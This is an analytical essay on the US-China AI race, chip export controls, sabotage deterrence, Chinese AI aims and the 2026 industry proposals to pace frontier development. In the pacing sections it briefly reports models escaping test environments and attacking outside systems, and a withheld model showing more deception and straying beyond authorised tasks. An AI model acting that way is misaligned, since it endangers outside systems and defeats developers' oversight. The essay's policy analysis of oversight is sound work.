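The case for staying ahead begins with what an authoritarian government could do with the best AI. Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that such a government could combine mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and constant propaganda into a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, and might extend it beyond its borders. He was most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party because China is second only to the United States in AI. He acknowledged that an American government could abuse AI too, but elections and courts would constrain it.

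The White House's version of the argument is more about power. *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. It proposes to remove regulations that slow developers, build data centres faster, and export American AI to allies while enforcing chip controls more strictly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has treated the controls partly as a bargaining asset, and in July 2025 he called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks. His department helped write the November 2026 rule, which suggests that he also wants to keep the lead.

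Amodei adds a second step that makes the argument much stronger. He wrote that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer of time, which they can use to build AI more carefully and still come out ahead. A country with a year's lead can pause for six months of safety work and stay ahead, but if two countries are level, neither can pause without falling behind. On this view, the controls serve the same purpose as an agreement, since they let the leader slow down without having to trust anyone.

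The worked example of two racing countries shows why that second step matters. Suppose the controls hold China back so much that the United States is in effect racing alone. At a danger of 30 percent, racing alone was worth 4 and a joint slowdown 6, so even a certain victory is worse than an agreement. If the United States spends its lead on safety and cuts the danger to 10 percent, victory is worth 8, which is better than the agreement. For anyone who puts the danger above the example's threshold of 20 percent, staying ahead is the better policy only if the lead is long enough to bring the danger down and the leader uses it to do so.

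### Whether a lead becomes power

A lead of a few months in model quality may not give a country much power over others. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that broadly useful technologies such as electricity changed the balance of power over decades. In his account, the countries that gained most were those that spread the technology through their whole economy, and they were not always the ones that invented it. If AI is similar, a Chinese factory with a model that is a few months old will outcompete an American factory with none, and chip controls matter mainly because they limit how many factories can run AI models.

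In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that recursive self-improvement could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He thought American chip controls would largely decide whether that happened, because the most capable systems would need millions of chips. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic gives his argument more support than it had when he wrote. A small lead may also have military value. For example, a model that finds a weakness in a rival's networks a few months before anyone else can repair it is useful even if it has no effect on the wider economy.

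Both sides can be right about different kinds of power, but they can't both be right about how urgent it is to stay ahead. The United States could slow down and lose little if Ding's pattern holds, but it would lose more if leads compound. In that case, losing control of the AI system behind the growing lead would also do more harm.

### Whether anyone spends a lead on safety

The missile race is a discouraging precedent for the second step. Satellites showed in 1961 that the United States had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four, but the United States did not use its lead to slow down. By 1967 it had 1,054 land-based launchers. Military services and manufacturers had plans under way, and nobody could be sure how long the lead would last.

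AI developers face similar pressure from one another. An American company that slows down to use the national lead for safety work loses ground to its American competitors long before China catches up, and chip controls don't prevent this. The companies' joint call for a slower pace in September 2026 suggests that they did not feel able to slow down separately. The Action Plan does not recommend that they do so, since it treats speed as the way to win.

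Defenders of the controls can reply that this is a reason to regulate American developers, not to give up the lead. Congress could require all of them to complete the same safety work, and a lead over China would make such a law easier to pass because it would carry less risk. This is a good answer, but it means that export controls are an incomplete safety policy without domestic regulation, and so far the American government has adopted only the controls.

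It is also uncertain how long the controls can maintain the buffer. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in November 2026 to close workarounds that were already supplying Chinese developers, but between those dates it loosened them for the H200. A developer that planned to use a 12-month lead could find that smuggling or better methods had cut it to four.

### The threat of sabotage

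In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that a bid for a decisive lead would invite sabotage by a rival that expected to lose. If China learned that an American project was about to produce superintelligence, it would have reason to stop the project. The United States could dictate to China if the project succeeded, and China would suffer along with everyone else if the project's makers lost control.

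Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe escalating ways for the United States or China to stop the other's AI project. Either could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They expect it to restrain both countries without a treaty, because neither could finish a bid for dominance that the other was determined to stop. For this reason they oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended in 2024. They still favour strict control of chips, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and more chip manufacturing in the United States.

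The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weak point. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when nobody can say how close it is. A state therefore risks starting a needless conflict by acting too early or achieving nothing by acting too late. Bombing also does not destroy knowledge, so an attack on one site may only delay a project whose lead rests on better methods or on weights that it has copied elsewhere.

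China may not dare to bomb a nuclear power, as an advocate of racing could argue, but lesser attacks such as sabotage are cheaper and easier to deny. Sabotage that caused a delay of several months would wipe out the present American lead. The advocate's best remaining answer is better security, which would make both spying and sabotage harder. But it would also make it harder for China to see that an American project was harmless, and a frightened rival with poor information is the most likely to strike too early.

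A weak rival can also be reckless. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, within a year of American officials revealing his shortage of long-range missiles, and many historians think he did it partly to close the gap. If MAIM works at all, it works better when the two sides are close and each has some idea of what the other is doing, whereas a policy of seeking the largest possible lead aims for the opposite.

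### A bargaining asset and a grievance

The United States can trade its controls for concessions, and it has already traded some of them. In July 2025 it dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The exchange took a few weeks, and each side could see whether the other had delivered, as should happen with matched steps. It shows that the two governments can manage such steps in this field.

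Washington has so far received magnets and money for easing its chip controls, and none of these bargains limited AI development on either side. Once the United States has made a concession for a 25 percent tariff, it can no longer trade that concession for a cap on training. Frequent reversals make its concessions less valuable still, because a Chinese official would have to wonder how long any future permission would last. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and four months later it approved the chip again.

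China has also retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and by opening an antitrust case against Nvidia. Each government can describe its own measures as a defence against the other's, which is a commercial version of the security dilemma. Sullivan's stated aim of keeping the largest lead possible makes this worse because no Chinese concession can satisfy it, whereas China could in principle satisfy an American aim of staying two generations ahead.

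The grievance matters for an agreement because the United States would see a joint slowdown as an equal sacrifice, while China could see it as agreeing to stay behind a country that had held it back. The United States could compensate China by easing the controls, but China's refusal of the H200 shows that it no longer sees access to finished chips as much of a concession. According to the Congressional Research Service, China has pressed instead for access to high-bandwidth memory, one of the main things its factories lack.

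Offering China memory chips and chipmaking equipment would be risky, because the United States could not take them back if China later broke its word. Rented computing power is safer to offer. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer in an afternoon and knows how much processing the customer has used. The November rule lets Washington license this kind of access, although officials wrote it to close a loophole rather than to prepare an offer.

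## What China is racing for

The White House says the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. If China wants the same thing, a joint slowdown would require both countries to delay pursuing it. If China mainly wants to use AI in its factories and hospitals, it would give up much less by accepting a limit on the most capable models. Chinese policy documents mostly describe the second aim, but the founders of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and Chinese officials have so far refused to slow down.

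### The official record

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and set three goals: to keep level with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus on using AI, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to health care. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in AI Plus, and identifies economic growth and China's demographic problems as the guidelines' most urgent priorities. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but its only commitment is to "explore development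 paths" towards it. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic, translating more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

China's diplomacy has the same emphasis. In July 2025, three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Under the Chinese plan, countries would test AI systems for risks and share information about threats, but also build more data centres and help poorer countries use AI. The plan sets no limit on how capable models may become.

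A year later Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, announced the founding of the new organisation. He said that AI must remain "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These measures did not include a slower pace, and he wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American chip controls. In November, two months after the American companies called for a slowdown, Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, asked Asian and Pacific leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI".

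Chinese officials take loss of control seriously enough that a safety framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee has listed it among the dangers of AI since September 2024. So the official record leaves room for an agreement, depending on what the agreement limits. A cap on training the largest models would leave most of AI Plus untouched, because factories can use existing models, but capping the total number of chips would hurt it badly, since running models for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of compute.

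Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, and the Soviet Union denied for years that it was trying to land on the Moon. The government's handling of chips is better evidence. Transformer reports no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state-led push for AGI would need. China also turned away most of the H200 chips that Washington had licensed. A government that expected the first AGI to be decisive would probably have taken them. But it might have refused them if it expected a long race, in which its own chip supply would matter more than a few months' progress.

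### What the companies say and do

Chinese founders have more ambitious goals than those set out in the policy documents. *中国最敢烧钱的4个男人，开始正面交锋* (刘, 2026) profiles the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, and describes the four companies as following different routes to AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng discussed his plans for AGI during a four-hour meeting with investors in July 2026. He has said that the real gap with the United States is between originality and imitation, and that a lag of a year or two matters less. Tang Jie of Zhipu has told his staff to concentrate on long tasks, autonomous agents and models that train themselves, which is a form of recursive self-improvement.

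The Chinese companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its public share offering, by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek was valued at 350 billion yuan (about $50 billion) in July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic each hope for a valuation of $1 trillion or more.

Transformer treats low spending as a sign that Chinese companies are running a different race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the article that they compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, thinks an AI has to act in the physical world to become truly general. But low spending is weak evidence of what Chinese developers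 are aiming for, because the chip shortage limits what they can buy and they might well spend like OpenAI if they could.

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and Xi encouraged them to in his July speech. This fits badly with a bid for a decisive lead, since a state seeking one would not let its companies hand their best work to its rival. Publishing weights makes more sense for a company that is behind, because open models attract users and outside engineers and push down the prices that the leaders can charge.

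Some of the engineers have other reasons to race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. Liu writes that other companies would end his career even if he stopped, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wants everyone to have cheap access to the most advanced AI, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. To him, a slowdown that left those two companies ahead would be worse than the race.

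Open release also limits what Beijing could deliver in an agreement. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed whether the government could catch a dangerous model before a company published its weights, and whether Xi's support for open source would last. Its scenarios for Chinese policy included leaving developers alone and nationalising their work.

### Chinese safety promises

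China's safety researchers have gone further than its government. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu. The statement was not binding, but it suggests that some of China's most senior scientists would support a limit on recursive self-improvement.

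Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu joined 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set a threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised as much. But each company chooses its own threshold, and Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing one.

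In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments from a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to test their models for dangers, maintain safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments don't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

*Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a 2026 visit to Chinese researchers, concedes that Chinese models in practice have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all of the American advantage. If so, other American developers are closer to their Chinese competitors than the national comparison implies, and common standards would require changes in both countries.

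### Where the race story came from

Transformer argues that American companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. It gives many examples:

- In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "a sales pitch".
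- In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for relaxing copyright limits on training data.

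The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same argument, urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's requested AI budget grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in that period.

The evidence that companies profited is solid, but it doesn't show that they invented the rivalry. Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project seems to have been baseless, but the State Council did publicly set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Sihao Huang, an AI policy researcher, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that engineers in Shenzhen were anxious to catch up and that the idea of "winning" strongly motivated the Chinese government. He thought engineers at American and British laboratories worried more about nearby competitors than about China.

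Companies have also used the story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has cited the race as a reason for Washington to keep chips from China, and Nvidia has cited it as a reason to sell them there. Not all of the story's supporters were looking for money. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to researchers who had worked on catastrophic risks from AI and feared what the first country to build AGI might do. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research centres involved, so it is criticising its own side here.

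China is a serious competitor, but the evidence that its government is racing to build AGI is thin. Believing that it is racing makes restraint look hopeless, and can also lead China to start. According to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and he later became one of the best-known advocates of winning it. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the White House's talk of dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

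### How China answered the call to slow down

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and tighter limits on what China could buy. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China the compute for frontier work.

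The state press then questioned the companies' motives. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares, and concluded that they wanted to protect their market position. The companies were doing these things. But one would expect the same of companies that want to slow down and would fall behind if they did so alone, so their conduct doesn't settle whether they were sincere.

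Beijing did acknowledge some dangers of AI. That same weekend, the minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that one of them was a threat to the security of China's political regime. The Communist Party has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls, whether or not it trusts Anthropic.

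Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that American developers may see risks that Chinese developers cannot, because American models are more advanced (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). He concluded that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agreed that people in American laboratories may be seeing more dangerous things.

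Xu's premise is reasonable, but his conclusion is odd as safety advice, since a developer can learn about a danger without building the system that poses it. American companies could show Chinese ones their test results, or the two countries' safety institutes could run the same tests. His conclusion is still useful as a statement of what it would take to persuade China. The games described earlier depend on both sides seeing the danger, and Xu was saying that the Chinese side does not yet see it.

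Nothing had changed by December, when Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

### Would China accept a limit?

On a hopeful reading, China wants AI mainly for economic growth and would give up little by accepting limits on frontier AI. On this reading, it objects to being told to slow down by companies that also want to cut off its chips. Its policy documents, its refusal of the H200 chip and its open models all fit this view.

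On a more suspicious reading, China says what suits a country that is behind. It praises openness because it gains from other people's work, and it would use any pause to catch up. Leavy (2026) argues against a slowdown on these grounds in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Xu's answer, the founders' plans and the model by Roussel and colleagues all fit this reading better. In that model, the country behind refuses a halt that would preserve the gap.

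The two readings may describe the same government at different times. According to a 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. If that pattern holds, Beijing would become more willing to restrain its developers as they caught up with their American rivals. This offers only modest encouragement, because the control has mostly been ideological and the pattern covers less than a decade. China's aims could also harden, and it could join a race to AGI late, as the Soviet Union did with the race to the Moon.

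China's response to a specific offer would reveal more about its aims than its speeches do, but some offers would reveal very little. If both countries agreed to train nothing more capable than today's best American model, American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue for several months until they reached the limit. China would gain from that offer on either reading of its aims, so accepting it would not show which is right. A better test is whether China would let others inspect its largest data centres before it had caught up, because a country that planned to go past the limit would have good reason to refuse.

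## The American AI companies' call for a slower pace in 2026

China rejected only one part of what the American companies asked for. The rest was limits on the companies themselves, which they and the US government could adopt without China's consent. By December 2026 the companies had accepted some outside scrutiny and OpenAI had held back one model, but no law or agreement required any company to develop AI more slowly than it wanted.

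### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this kind of development.

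The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They thought society might need "the option to buy time", and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. People who disagreed about how soon a slowdown would be necessary probably found this limited request easier to sign.

Many of the signatories directed research at competing companies. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and several of Anthropic's founders. Amodei was the only chief executive among the first 20 names on the list. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

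### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei proposed mechanisms for slowing AI development. Four days earlier, according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had attracted wide attention with posts warning that AI development was accelerating dangerously. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and that models at several companies had escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. He wanted developers to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had.

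| Step | What it asks for | Who has to act | Status in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators, such as METR, get continuing access like an employee's, check safety practices and report incidents | Each company | Anthropic commits to it immediately |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The industry, with government help | A proposal |
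| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Governments, including China's | A hope |

The first step would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but it would not itself slow anyone down. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step would slow American development, but he acknowledges that some useful forms of it are "legally challenging".

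His third step, the most cautiously worded, was that democratic governments should attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible" while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. He restated it in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as a proposal that the United States pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also backed three bills to restrain China (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security).

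This combination follows from Amodei's view that democracies must stay ahead, which Anthropic also argues in a paper on where the two countries could stand in 2028. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Beijing would find the offer difficult to accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that Washington could get such a deal only by threatening to throttle Chinese development. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest.

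Altman, Musk and Google's leadership endorsed the essay the same weekend. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described the leaders' statements as "new commitments", but the only commitment in Amodei's plan was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. A company can agree that everyone should slow down without having to change anything itself until someone proposes a date or a limit.

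### The White House Accord

President Trump did not want a slowdown or new safety rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He also doubted that outsiders could regulate the companies' models, telling reporters that the models were "very complex" and very hard to get into. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who misused them. That addresses the fear of criminals using AI, but it does little about a model that acts against its developer's wishes. A few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had also rejected the idea behind Amodei's third step.

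What he would accept was a promise by the companies to police themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six executives signed on 29 September, contains a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should establish four layers of control:

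1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
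4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But the Accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

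None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. An auditor who found a serious fault could cause a delay, but only if the company chose to wait until it had fixed the problem. The third layer is also weaker than Amodei's first step. An auditor under the Accord checks the controls a company has set up for itself, while an embedded evaluator would also examine how the company trains its models and whether it keeps its wider safety commitments. Still, the Accord got all six companies to accept some outside review, even though Trump had just said that the models were hard for outsiders to understand.

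Amodei and Zuckerberg called the Accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters that everyone had to work together to "win safely", which suggests that the White House had left little room for talk of slowing down.

### Five principles and a speed limit

Amodei's November essay turned from voluntary promises to legislation. He wants a federal law to contain at least five elements:

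- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier

Anthropic had long supported the first of these for commercially released models. The first three would mainly make development safer and more visible, while the last two could slow it.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that the law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. Liability could restrain companies even while Congress does nothing. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic has told prospective investors that its products may bring "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits deter companies less effectively when a disaster would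 be too large for them to pay for. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability can't replace regulation.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes how a speed limit might work as a company policy. A developer would estimate how fast it could improve its models while its current safety methods still kept up, and would promise to go no faster. To speed up, it would have to improve its safety methods first.

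Measuring the speed is the hard part. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the law allowed a doubling, Anthropic could be well within the limit or far over it, and could plausibly argue in either case that it had complied. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing differently, as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, regulators would have to judge whether a model had reached a certain level, which is easier than judging how fast a company was progressing but still depends on good tests.

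### What companies have delayed

The clearest delay came from OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

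OpenAI gave up a finished product for safety reasons while its competitors kept selling theirs. This was a change from earlier in the year, when its executives brushed aside internal safety warnings, according to New York Times reporting that Basu describes. But customers waited only about a month longer than planned, and nothing suggests that OpenAI held the model back as part of a bargain.

Delaying a release also may not slow development. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a company, where researchers can use a model that the public never sees. If OpenAI's engineers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra while the company withheld it, the next model could have arrived just as soon. A speed limit would therefore have to cover training and internal use. Only people with access to the company could check compliance, so embedded evaluators matter more to a slowdown than the Accord's auditors.

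Altman also postponed OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may reduce pressure from stock-market investors, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On the day of the Accord, Altman presented many new products designed to work more independently.

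Anthropic's main action so far has been to begin working with embedded evaluators, which Amodei reported in November. The public learns less from evaluators if the company can redact their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but Mowshowitz thinks its record on this is mixed.

### Who gains, and whether it is legal

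The most common objection is that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. An equal limit on everyone tends to preserve the existing ranking, as it did in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Amodei himself says an advantage of a coordinated slowdown is that companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

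However, this explains Anthropic's support better than Altman's or Musk's. If the plan's main effect were to keep Anthropic in first place, its competitors should have opposed it. Their endorsements committed them to little, so they are weak evidence of sincerity, but they are some evidence against the idea that only the leader stood to gain. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and does not dispute that the race is dangerous. His objection applies much more strongly to the Accord than to a law that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

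Competition law is a more practical obstacle. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint decision to delay better models could look like one. Concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule by which a society of professional engineers banned its members from bidding competitively. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, which is close to what the AI companies would have to argue.

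The companies could avoid the problem in several ways. Each can slow down on its own, or let evaluators in, without an agreement with its competitors. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, though this would not stop private lawsuits. Congress could remove the problem entirely by imposing the limit itself. But Trump opposes legislation, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI "elusive". The companies therefore need the government's help to coordinate fully, but it has so far asked them to manage by themselves.

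Investors, like competitors, put pressure on companies not to slow down. Anthropic's leaked prospectus sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, and warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Despite that warning, investors will still expect the growth that the prospectus describes. If one company slowed down, its customers and investors would move to another. A legal limit on all of the companies would lower everyone's growth without giving any American competitor an advantage, so investors would have less reason to punish a company for obeying it.

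### What the extra time costs and what it buys

A slower pace also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delays such cures by a year, people will die that year of diseases that could have been cured, while everyone else benefits from the added safety.

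About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, counting only people alive now. If the disaster would kill one person in ten, the reduction would have to be more than 7.5 points. The case for waiting is therefore strong for anyone who takes extinction seriously and believes the time would reduce the danger, but much weaker for someone who expects smaller accidents. A delay would also lose fewer lives than this rough calculation assumes, because hospitals and drug companies could go on using existing models.

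When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

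His comparison could still apply if future systems are as far beyond today's models as today's are beyond those of 2023, because researchers may again be studying the wrong systems. But today's models already cheat and hack in ways their developers did not intend, so researchers can at least test remedies on real failures. Other precautions do not depend on the models. The economics newsletter Noahpinion, introducing work by the Institute for Progress, mentions better security around biological laboratories as one use of the time. Governments need months or years to install such protections and write laws, even when AI research speeds up.

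Amodei has in mind a large but not extreme slowdown. If critical capabilities are two years away at the present pace, delaying them by one year means cutting the pace by a third, and delaying them by two years means cutting it in half. Halving the pace would roughly cancel the recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

### How much time Americans can buy alone

If China does not agree to slow down, the size of the American lead limits how long American companies can slow down without losing it. Suppose they are four months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese developers gain half a month every month and draw level after eight months. In that time the Americans make four months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed them by four months. The milder the slowdown, the longer it can last, but the total delay when the Chinese draw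 level always equals the initial lead.

Four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants, but Chinese progress would probably slow too, because some of it comes from copying American models. If Chinese progress fell to three-quarters of its present speed while American progress fell to half, a four-month lead would last 16 months and give the American companies eight extra months. A seven-month lead would give them 14. Stricter chip controls could extend this further, which is one reason Amodei wants them alongside a slowdown. The American lead would still be gone by the end of the slowdown, and companies would be under pressure to speed up long before then. Forethought's version of a speed limit allows for this pressure by letting a developer break the limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor".

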